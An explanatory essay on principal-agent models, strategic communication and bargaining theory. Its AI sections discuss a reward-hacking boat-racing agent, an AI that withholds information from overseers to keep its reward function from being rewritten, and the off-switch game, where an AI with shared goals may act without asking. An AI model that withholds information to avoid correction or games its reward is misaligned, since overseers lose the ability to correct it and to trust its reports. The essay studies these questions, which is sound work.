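*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who can only make proposals. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A busy minister who signs whatever the officials have drafted has formal authority but not real authority.

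The model works like this:

1. There are at least three possible projects, which look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither party would choose a project blindly.
2. The principal chooses how hard to investigate, which gives it a probability E of learning what every project is worth. The subordinate does the same and learns with probability e. The higher the probability already is, the more it costs to raise it further.
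3. An informed principal picks its own favourite project. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal of an informed subordinate, who proposes the subordinate's favourite. If neither is informed, nothing happens and both get 0.

The principal's favourite is worth B to the principal, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate. The congruence parameters α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, describe how well each party's favourite suits the other. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, and the principal's favourite is worth βb to the subordinate. In the earlier example with normally distributed payoffs, α would be ρ, because each agent expected ρ times as much from the other's choice as from its own.

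The principal's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of effort

If the principal raises E, it gets B more often, but it gives up the eαB that it could have expected by relying on the subordinate. The marginal benefit of informing itself is therefore

B − αeB = (1 − αe)B

The subordinate's expected payoff is E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of effort. What it learns matters only if the principal hasn't learned it too, so its marginal benefit from learning is (1 − E)b.

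Suppose B and b are both 100. If e is 0.5, the principal's marginal benefit is 95 when α is 0.1 but 55 when α is 0.9, because a principal that can trust its subordinate has less need to check. The subordinate's marginal benefit is 80 when E is 0.2 but 20 when E is 0.8, because a well-informed principal will usually make its own choice.

To find the equilibrium, suppose also that the two efforts cost 100E² and 100e².

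| α | Principal informed | Subordinate informed | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 26% | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 29% | 32.7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 32% | 41.6 |

As the subordinate's choices come to suit the principal better, the principal learns less and the subordinate learns more. The chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 62% to 56%, but the principal still gains because it cares less about which of them is informed.

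A knowledgeable principal discourages an agent only when the work requires initiative. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling. In that case, closer checks improve behaviour.

### Staying ignorant as a commitment

Since the principal's knowledge discourages the subordinate, the principal may do better with less of it. When α is 0.9, the principal's equilibrium payoff is 41.6. If it could commit to learning nothing, the subordinate would raise e to 0.5, and the principal's expected payoff would be 0.5 × 90 = 45. When α is 0.5, the same commitment would bring only 25, less than the 32.7 in the table. Committing to learn nothing therefore helps the principal only if it can largely trust the subordinate's choice.

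The principal can't just promise to stay ignorant. If the subordinate believed the promise and chose an e of 0.5, the principal's marginal benefit from learning would be 55, and the first bit of learning would take almost no effort, so the principal would have reason to break the promise. The subordinate has to see that the principal can't easily investigate. Overload can achieve this, because a manager with too many subordinates has no time to study each one's work. Aghion and Tirole show that in their model the best number of subordinates is always past the point where adding one more would be worthwhile if the others kept working as hard. They add that resolving to play golf wouldn't have the same effect, because nothing stops the manager from going back to the office.

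The principal can also give the subordinate the right to decide. The subordinate then learns more, because nobody can overrule it, and the principal learns less. In the numerical example, with β equal to α, giving up this right raises the principal's payoff from 41.6 to 42.3 when α is 0.9 but lowers it from 32.7 to 29.6 when α is 0.5.

### When a subordinate helps the principal to learn

The subordinate may know something at the start that would make the principal's investigation easier, such as which projects are worth looking at. Sharing this raises E. For each unit of E, the subordinate gains βb from the principal's choice and loses the eb it would have expected from its own, so it shares the information if β is greater than e.

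With α and β both at 0.5, e is 0.29 and the subordinate shares what it knows. With both at 0.1, e is 0.26 and the subordinate keeps quiet, because a better-informed principal would mostly use the knowledge to overrule it. If the subordinate had the right to decide, it would share in both cases, since the principal's knowledge would only be used when the subordinate found nothing. So a principal whose values differ a lot from its subordinate's can learn more by giving up control. Aghion and Tirole doubt that a subordinate with the right to decide would always be so open in a richer model. For example, it might hide that both parties want the same project so that it could hold out for more money.

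### Advice that nobody can check

In the model of authority, the subordinate decides whether to share a helpful fact. It can also shade the truth if the principal has no way of checking. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who doesn't know it but has to act. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through the standard example. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, which costs nothing, and the receiver then chooses a number a. Their losses are

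receiver's loss = (θ − a)²

sender's loss = (θ + b − a)²

The difference between the actions the sender and receiver prefer is b. The sender might be a department that knows how much money it needs, and the receiver a head office that wants to grant exactly that much. The department always wants b more than it needs.

If head office believed every figure it heard, the department would add b to its true need. Head office would expect this and subtract b, and the department would then have reason to add more. But a rough statement can be credible, because exaggerating it would mean asking for far too much.

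Suppose the department says only whether its need is below or above some cut t. Head office then grants the middle of the range, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For the department to be truthful on both sides of the cut, it has to be indifferent between the two grants when its need is exactly t. The amount it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

t + b = ½ × [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ]

This gives t = ½ − 2b. If b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. A department that needs 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits its need is low.

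A range of width w contributes w³/12 to the receiver's expected loss. With the cut at 0.3, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, against 0.083 with no message. The sender's expected loss is b² higher than the receiver's in both cases, so the message reduces both losses by the same amount.

If there are more messages, the same condition has to hold at every cut, and it makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. The widths of N ranges add up to 1, so

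N × (width of the narrowest range) + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The narrowest range must have a positive width, so the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| b | Messages | Cuts | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |

The ranges are narrowest for small needs because a department that admits to a small need is speaking against its own interest, so head office can take it more literally. When b is 0.25, the department can't convey anything, even though the grants the two sides want are still perfectly correlated.

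There is always another equilibrium in which the sender talks nonsense and the receiver ignores it. Before the sender learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Wolitzky reports an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting that one. It rules out any equilibrium in which a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving its state to the receiver. With b at 0.1, a department that needs nothing would like 0.1. If head office ignored all messages it would grant 0.5, so the department would rather prove its need and get 0. In the equilibrium with two messages it gets 0.15, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is. (The original proof that these equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected. The theorem itself stands.)

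### How general is this?

When both parties want the same action in every state, the sender can reveal everything, while in a constant-sum game talk is useless. The budget example suggests that communication improves steadily as interests move from opposed to aligned, but it involves only one adviser reporting one number.

Wolitzky describes a counterexample by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one, whatever their quality. The seller can still say truthfully which good is better, because it doesn't care which one the buyer takes. If the goods' values and the buyer's alternative are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

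A receiver with two advisers might also get the whole truth from both by threatening to respond to conflicting reports with an action both advisers would hate. The threat can work only if such an action exists and would be the receiver's best choice under some belief about the state.

### When a better-informed adviser is less use

In the budget example, head office would be better off if the department knew less. Keep b at 0.1, but suppose the department knows only which quarter of the range its need falls in. Head office grants the middle of the quarter the department names. The department would like 0.1 more than this, but naming the next quarter would bring 0.25 more, so it tells the truth. Head office's expected loss is then only 0.005. Now let the department learn its exact need. If it needs 0.24, it would like 0.34, so it does better to claim the second quarter. Head office can no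 longer trust the four statements, and the best they can do is the cut at 0.3, with a loss of 0.031. This happens only when head office knows that the department has the finer information and b is large compared with the differences the department can now see.

An adviser who must spend effort or resources to get information may hold none of it back, even from a listener who only partly shares its values. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, finds that such an adviser communicates everything it has learned in every equilibrium. It has little reason to work to learn a distinction that it won't convey.

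Better information can also hurt the principal when the informed party makes the decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies organisations that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the case to a person who has additional information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. The child protection service automatically accepts the highest-scoring reports for investigation, and a social worker decides on the rest.

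Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the probability of maltreatment, p, is above 40%, and say investigating is worth p − 0.4 to it. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and investigates only when p is above 70%. The algorithm estimates p at 75% for one case.

| What the social worker knows besides the score | Payoff to the service if the social worker decides |
|---|---|
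| Nothing | 0.35 |
| A hunch that moves the probability to 65% or 85% | 0.225 |
| Strong evidence that moves it to 30% or 90% | 0.375 |

With no extra evidence, the social worker investigates, as the service would want. With the hunch, the social worker drops the case half the time, even though the service would still investigate at that probability. The strong evidence, unlike the hunch, leads to the decisions the service would have made itself.

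Xu proves that delegation strictly benefits the principal only in cases like the last one, where the agent's information can lead to either action and the principal would have agreed each time. A better-informed agent can make delegation worse if the public evidence favours the action the agent is less inclined to take. Closer alignment between agent and principal never lowers the principal's payoff. Requiring a human to make every final decision can therefore lead to worse decisions than leaving some of them to the algorithm.

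### When disagreement leads to more learning

In the model of authority, the subordinate learned more when its values were closer to the principal's. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where some disagreement leads to more learning. A president must choose an expert to decide between two policies. Everyone gets 1 if the policy is right for the circumstances and 0 if it is wrong. The experts want what the president wants, but start with different beliefs about which policy is right. An expert can find out for certain, but c is then subtracted from the expert's payoff and not from the president's.

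Suppose the president is 80% sure that the second policy is right, and c is 0.3. An expert with the same belief expects 0.8 from choosing the second policy without investigating and 0.7 from investigating, so this expert doesn't investigate, and the president expects 0.8. An expert who thinks both policies are equally likely to be right expects 0.5 without investigating, so this expert investigates and always chooses correctly. The president then gets 1. In general, an expert investigates if c is smaller than the probability they give to the policy they think is less likely to be right.

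In this example the ideal expert is completely undecided. Ilinov and colleagues also study experts who can choose what kind of evidence to gather, where more informative evidence is harder to gather. An expert's initial belief then influences which mistakes they take care to avoid, so disagreement also has a downside for the president. The president does best with an expert who leans the same way but less strongly. Experts with suitably different preferences can serve the president equally well.

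Related results depend on other conditions. As Ilinov and colleagues report, Szalay showed in 2005 that a principal can gain by banning the safe option, because an agent who can't play safe has more reason to find out which risky option is better. Che and Kartik showed in 2009 that an adviser who disagrees with the principal may work harder to find evidence to persuade them. In their model, though, the adviser chooses only how hard to look. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that if the adviser could also choose what to look for, disagreement would lead to different evidence instead of more.

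In all these results, only the agent bears the burden of learning, so even an agent who completely shares the principal's view learns less than the principal would like. If the agent already has the information, a difference in values doesn't have the benefit of motivating it to learn more.

### Incomplete contracts and AI

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything or describe it clearly enough for a court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward function designers give an AI system is incomplete for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. So a system and its designers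 may have different goals even though the designers chose the system's goal.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model of authority to AI systems that might resist correction. A human overseer has formal authority over such a system, but has real authority only with enough information to know when to intervene. Earlier models mostly had the AI predict human intervention from past human behaviour. The model of authority suggests that the AI's beliefs about what the human knows also matter, because they may affect how much the AI learns and whether it shares the information its overseers need. An AI that expects its designers to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep its current one. Designers therefore have to weigh the value of informed oversight against its effect on how the system performs.

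The condition for sharing, that β is greater than e, could be demanding. An AI that was informed 95% of the time would help its overseers learn only if the option they would choose gave it more than 95% of what its own favourite would. So as an AI becomes better at finding things out, its goals have to be closer to its overseers' for it to remain open with them. The part of the model about effort may apply less well to AI, since it assumes that the subordinate has to give up something it cares about to learn, and an AI system might learn a great deal without doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative, because they don't know how, or whether, such systems will develop.

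They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might show how well aligned it is, because a badly aligned system loses more from intervention. Counting the requests wouldn't be enough, because a system could ask often about matters where it agrees with the humans and stay silent about the rest.

### The same goals but different information

An AI may also have good reasons not to ask. In the off-switch game, a 2017 model, an AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. If the AI wants what the human wants and the human knows everything relevant, the AI never does worse by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goals but lets each side know things the other doesn't.

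In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them the following payoffs, and not running it gives both 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
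|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The AI and the human do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, and approves it only on version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, more than any other plan achieves.

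Waiting is therefore useful partly as a message, and it loses that use if the AI always waits. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision without a message, so the AI can always wait if that side is the human and never needs to wait if that side is the AI. The same is true if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, because the side that is told can then decide.

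The AI can wait less often as the human becomes better informed. In a second example, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait and the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the AI should run type A at once and wait only with type B, which the human refuses only on version 1.0. This avoids the −5 payoff and raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Garber and colleagues find that making the AI less informed can also make it wait less often.

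Limited communication can have the same effect. For any number of messages the AI can already send, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which allowing one more message changes the AI from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Neither extra messages nor extra information lowers the expected payoff as long as both sides follow the best joint plan. This fits the earlier result for common-interest games.

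A human who draws no conclusion from the AI's question can't follow a plan that depends on drawing one. Giving that human more information can then lower the payoff, so even an AI with identical goals might have a reason to leave the human less informed. This makes it harder to judge a system's alignment by how often it asks for input, since an AI that wants exactly what the human wants may still ask nothing or withhold information.

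These results assume that the two sides interact only once and that asking carries no penalty. They also measure the value of acting without approval only for an AI that shares the human's goals. In the file example, requiring the AI to always ask would lower the expected payoff by 0.75, a loss that a human unsure of the AI's goals might reasonably accept.

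## If agents can bargain, does one agent's new capability still harm the other?

Agents with different goals can make a deal instead of fighting or leaving the choice to whichever of them has the authority. A deal saves the resources they would have used up in a fight. But its terms depend on each agent's outside option, which is what that agent gets if there is no deal. A new capability can improve one agent's outside option and so get it better terms at the other's expense, even if the agent never uses the capability.

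Suppose i and j run a restaurant that earns 100 a day as long as both work there. If they can't agree on how to divide the money, the restaurant closes and each takes a job elsewhere that pays 20. Both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 20 to closing, so they have a reason to agree, but they still have to choose a division.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. An agent's gain from a deal is what it receives minus its outside option, and Nash's bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Let S be the surplus, meaning everything the two can make together, let d(i) and d(j) be their outside options, and let x be i's share. The product is then

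(x − d(i)) × (S − x − d(j))

The two gains always add up to S − d(i) − d(j), and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each agent gets its outside option plus half of what remains:

i's share = d(i) + (S − d(i) − d(j))/2 = (S + d(i) − d(j))/2

With S = 100 and outside options of 20, each agent gets 50. If j then trains as an accountant or a pastry chef, j could earn 40 elsewhere, but only the pastry training would also raise the restaurant's earnings, to 130.

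| j's new skill | Restaurant earns | j could earn elsewhere | i gets | j gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Accountancy | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Pastry-making | 130 | 40 | 55 | 75 |

The accountancy course costs i 10 a day, although j stays at the restaurant and never does any accounting. The pastry course improves j's outside option by just as much, but i gains from it because the restaurant earns more. In general, i loses from a new capability if

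rise in j's outside option > rise in the surplus + rise in i's outside option

A new capability also harms i if it lets j worsen i's outside option. If j could ruin i's reputation with other employers, leaving i able to earn only 10 elsewhere, i's share would fall from 50 to 45 even if j never did so.

Since accountancy raises j's income from 50 to 60, j would pay up to 10 a day for a qualification that produces nothing. Suppose it costs 6 a day. If only j qualifies, j ends up with 54 and i with 40. That gives i a reason to qualify too, because equal outside options return them to 50 each, which leaves i with 44 after paying for the course. Both are now 6 worse off than if neither had qualified, and neither can gain by giving up the qualification alone. They avoid a fight, but they still spend money to strengthen their positions in case of one.

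### Does an option that nobody would take really matter?

i might object that j is bluffing. With an equal split j gets 50, so leaving for a job that pays 40 would be a mistake. If the talks could end only by j choosing to leave, i could hold out for 50, and j's qualification would matter only once it was worth more than 50 elsewhere.

Nash's rule suits talks that might collapse even though both sides want a deal, for instance because they quarrel or each asks for too much. If talks collapsed, i would lose 30 relative to an equal split and j only 10, so i has more reason to give way. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a 1953 game of this kind by Nash. Both players name a demand at the same time and receive it if the two demands are compatible. Otherwise they probably get only their outside options, and as that probability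 approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. Players who take turns making offers also end up close to this solution if they are patient enough. So how much an unused capability harms i depends partly on how the talks could fail.

The rule also has a justification that doesn't depend on any particular way of negotiating. Nash laid down four conditions for a reasonable rule:

- The agents don't pass up a deal that would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
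- If their positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- The choice of units for an agent's utility makes no difference to the deal.
- Removing deals that the agents wouldn't have chosen makes no difference either. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) proves that only Nash's rule meets all four conditions. We can choose utility scales so that both outside options are worth 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each agent 1. No possible deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the agents could agree on a lottery that almost always gave them (1, 1) and occasionally gave them the other deal, and the product of their expected utilities would exceed 1, which is supposed to be the largest possible. If every deal adding up to 2 or less were available, the agents' positions would be interchangeable,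 so a rule that meets the conditions would give each of them 1. The real problem is this imaginary one with some deals removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, the fourth condition implies that it is still the answer.

### A different rule for dividing the gains

In the restaurant, agent i could lose only through a change in outside options, because a larger surplus always meant more money for both agents. The same is true whenever agents can transfer what they value to each other without loss. When they can't, Nash's rule can harm an agent even if outside options stay the same and the possible deals improve.

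Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed another rule for this reason. In their example, each deal is a pair of utilities, with j's first, and both outside options are worth 0. The agents can reach (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery between them, and Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). Then j gains a capability that makes (1, 0.7) possible. For any utility j might get above 0, i could now get more than before. With j at 0.75, for example, the most i can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775. Yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), because the product of its utilities is 0.7, compared with about 0.56 for the old deal. As a result, i loses 0.05 even though the new capability only improved the available deals.

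Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses each agent's ideal, which is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other at least as well off as its outside option. The rule picks the best deal that moves both agents the same fraction of the way from their outside options to their ideals. Here both ideals are 1 before and after the change, and each agent goes from 0.75 to about 0.77. The rule keeps Nash's first three conditions and replaces the fourth with monotonicity, which requires that i doesn't lose if the possible deals expand and j's ideal stays the same.

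The drawback of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is that deals nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose two agents with outside options of 0 are dividing 100, and a new law forbids i to take more than 60. An equal split is still legal, so Nash's rule still gives each agent 50. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, i gets 37.5 and j gets 62.5, because the law lowers i's ideal to 60 while j's is still 100.

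By the same sums, a new capability can do harm under this rule too. If the law had limited j instead of i, j would get 37.5 and i would get 62.5. A capability that let j escape the limit would raise j to 50 and lower i to 50. Monotonicity doesn't protect i here because the capability has raised j's ideal.

An unused outside option can also do more harm under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule than under Nash's. Suppose j's outside option rises from 0 to 0.3 in the 1975 example, before the possible deals expand. Nash's solution stays at (0.75, 0.75), because that deal is at a sharp corner of the set of possible deals. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, j's payoff rises to 0.79 and i's falls to 0.63. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, treats this sensitivity as a matter of fairness. He requires an agent's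 payoff to rise whenever its own outside option does, and shows that this requirement helps single out Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

Under the egalitarian rule, which gives both agents the same gain in utility, expanding the set of possible deals never harms either agent if their outside options stay the same. But the rule treats a unit of one agent's utility as equal to a unit of the other's. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's utility moves the egalitarian tariff from 1/2 to 2/3, even though neither side's preferences change. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends a rule that picks the deal with the highest total utility, after scaling each agent's utility so that its best possible outcome counts as 1. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, this rule's choice also moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1,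 0.7), so i's loss there isn't unique to Nash's rule.

None of this changes the figures for the restaurant, because Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the egalitarian rule all give i a share of (S + d(i) − d(j))/2 when agents divide money and value every unit of it equally. In other cases, as Nalebuff (2019) points out, each side will argue for whichever principle favours it. He once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide a $5 million saving on ingredients. Dividing it in proportion to size would have given his company about $2,500, while Nash's formula would have given it half, assuming that neither company could make the saving alone. Being large helps an agent in bargaining only if it changes what happens when there is no deal.

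### What an agent will settle for

Two agents with the same chance of winning a fight may accept very different deals. An agent's deal preferences are the features of its preferences that determine which deals it accepts, such as its attitude to risk, how fast its returns diminish, and whether it wants others to lose.

Suppose i can fight for 100 units of a resource, with a 30% chance of getting them all and a 70% chance of getting nothing. If its utility is linear in the amount it gets, it won't settle for less than 30 units. If its utility is instead the square root of the amount, fighting has an expected utility of 0.3 × √100 = 3. Getting 9 units for certain has the same utility, so i will settle for anything above 9.

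The other agent, j, has the remaining 70% chance. Nash's rule then gives these deals.

| i's utility | j's utility | Least i accepts | Least j accepts | i gets | j gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Square root | Linear | 9 | 70 | 18.6 | 81.4 |
| Linear | Square root | 30 | 49 | 40.7 | 59.3 |
| Square root | Square root | 9 | 49 | 28.4 | 71.6 |

When both agents have linear utility, neither gains from a deal unless fighting also uses up resources. When at least one has square-root utility, both can gain, because that agent would give up part of its expected winnings to avoid the risk. But the other agent gets part of this benefit. Facing a linear j, a square-root i gets 18.6, much less than the 30 it would win on average by fighting, though it still prefers the deal. Kıbrıs reports a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that an agent does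 better when its opponent is more risk-averse, under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

This gives agents a reason to hide their caution. If i had square-root utility but could convince j that its utility was linear, a linear j would have to give it 30. In Kıbrıs's tariff example under Nash's rule, both sides do best to claim linear utility, whatever their true utilities are. When both claim it in the contest over the resource, their stated minimums add up to the whole 100, so if either exaggerated even slightly, there would be no deal that both would admit is acceptable.

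Suppose i has no use for more than 10 units. Its 30% chance of winning is then worth as much to it as 3 units for certain. Nash's rule gives it 10, which is all it wants, and a linear j gets the other 90 instead of the 70 it could expect from fighting. This assumes that i would keep the whole resource if it won, including what it couldn't use. The next table shows how i fares when j becomes more likely to win.

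| i's preferences | i's share if j's chance of winning is 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Square-root utility | 18.6 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Satisfied by 10 units | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

If i is satisfied with little, it loses nothing when j's chance of winning rises from 70% to 80%, because j still does best by giving i all it can use. Once j's chance is above about 82%, i's bargaining position is too weak to get that much, and j's new capability harms i as well.

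Agents with increasing returns are at the other extreme. If i's utility is the square of the amount it gets, a 30% chance of getting all 100 units is worth as much to it as 54.8 units for certain. Two such agents with equal chances of winning would each insist on at least 70.7 units, and no division of 100 units can give both of them that much. They could still agree to toss a coin for the whole resource, which would give them the same chances as a fight but avoid the losses from fighting.

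### Spite and refusals

An agent that wants others to lose demands more from a deal, because the other's gain lowers its own utility. In the restaurant example with outside options of 20, if i's utility is its own pay minus half of j's, closing the restaurant is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to i. A share of x is worth x − (100 − x)/2, which is at least 10 only if x is at least 40. If j cares only about its own pay, it will accept any share above 20, so Nash's rule puts i's share halfway between 40 and 80, at 60. That is 10 more than i would get if it also cared only about its own pay.

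If j is equally spiteful, they go back to 50 each but have less to gain from agreeing, since each now insists on at least 40. If each dislikes the other's pay as much as they value their own, each insists on 50. An equal split is then no better for either of them than closing, because they care only about the difference in their pay. If both are any more spiteful, they close the restaurant.

Refusing unequal splits has a similar effect. Suppose i won't accept less than 45, whatever the alternative is. When j qualifies as an accountant and its outside option rises to 40, j would rather give i 45 than close the restaurant. The refusal halves i's loss, provided j believes i would carry it out. But a larger rise in j's outside option can leave both worse off because of the refusal. If it rises to 60, Nash's rule would give i 30 and j 70, but j won't take less than 60 and i won't take less than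 45. The restaurant closes and they get 20 and 60, each 10 less than under Nash's rule.

People sometimes refuse a deal because of the kind of thing it offers, however much of it they would get. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses research on sacred values, such as those at stake in disputes over abortion or holy land. Offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give it up in return for another sacred value.

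### Compromise between value systems

Tomasik mainly discusses deals between groups that want different futures. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI as versatile as a human, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

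They could instead agree to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They could also keep some animals of every species, and make robot animals for people who mainly enjoy the spectacle. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this at 60, so both would prefer it to the race. The deal works because each side can give up what matters little to it and keep what matters most.

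Tomasik thinks the terms of a compromise should follow each side's chance of winning, and he works through a case in which the ecologists' chance is 80%. He uses a simple curve for the possible deals, on which the ecologists get 100 minus one hundredth of the square of what the welfarists get. Under Nash's rule, the welfarists would get about 33 and the ecologists about 89, instead of the 20 and 80 they could expect from the race. If the chances were even, the welfarists would get about 61. The welfarists therefore do better with the compromise than with the race in both cases. But when the ecologists' chance rises from 50% to 80%, the welfarists lose about 28 under the compromise, nearly as much as the 30 they would lose in the race. Tomasik accepts this, writing that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, however much it offends our sense of fairness.

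He identifies two sources of gain. The first is that agents may need different resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while one that wants to run happy simulated minds needs stars for energy, so both gain by trading planets for stars. The second is that risk-averse agents gain from certainty, as people do when they buy insurance. For example, someone who only wants one copy of herself to live forever needs almost nothing on a cosmic scale. She has a negligible chance of winning the race, but a compromise could make her nearly certain of getting what she wants.

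These gains could be much smaller than the first example suggests. The figure of 60 is only an illustration, and it depends on both sides having many concerns of unequal importance. In a footnote, Tomasik grants that agents with linear utility and completely exclusive goals gain nothing. An agent that wants as much of one thing as possible is close to this case. It would gain from exchanging planets for stars, or from avoiding a destructive war, but the insurance argument doesn't apply to it.

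Tomasik also asks why such compromises aren't more common. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury, and charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate could agree to give matching sums to some third cause instead. He suggests that each side may overestimate its own strength or have reasons to misrepresent it. A side that expects to grow stronger may also prefer to wait. Tomasik says he wouldn't compromise early on wild-animal suffering for too little in return, because he thinks the movement against it could grow a great deal.

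### Values that leave little to bargain over

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers competitors for whom compromise might not work. He distinguishes two ways competition can go badly. In an arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so an agreement can help both. But competition can also favour some values over others, and an agreement may not fix that.

One hope is that good values carry no such handicap. Under AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. An agent that wants a happy universe could gather resources exactly as a paperclip maker would, and differ only in what it then used them for.

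Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip maker would gladly sign a treaty against this because it can't make paperclips from burned galaxies, but the locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn them. If burning galaxies also gives it a lead in the race, agents that want to use the resources for something else will fall behind.

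Carlsmith mentions that good agents may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, having vulnerable people to protect, and spending time reflecting while others act. He also worries that competition could produce locusts, because an agent that comes to want resources and growth for their own sake may gain an advantage over one that still treats them as a means.

Carlsmith doesn't expect locusts to agree to restrain themselves, so he concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from arising or growing powerful. This frightens him too, because the necessary control could turn into tyranny or stagnation, and might not be possible. He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, their world might still contain some of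 what people value.

One member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that bad agents could have handicaps of their own. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that it was a little like cheating to choose the rival from all possible value systems and then define it as wanting exactly what others hope to prevent. Another audience member objected that market competition rewards giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people's preferences in proportion to their money, so they would serve good values only as long as the people who held those values could pay.

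A commenter on the published version disputed how much locusts would destroy, arguing that if territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, locusts can burn only what they reach first. The commenter put the chance that defense is easier at perhaps 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people were about this.

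The dispute over defence also affects whether one could bargain with locusts. Carlsmith is right that a locust has no reason to join a treaty against waste, but it might accept a border. If defence is easy, attacking its neighbours would use up resources that it could have spent on expanding elsewhere, so it would give up little by accepting a border. If attack is easy, it can expect to take its neighbours' galaxies anyway, so they would have to hand over most of what they own for it to prefer peace.

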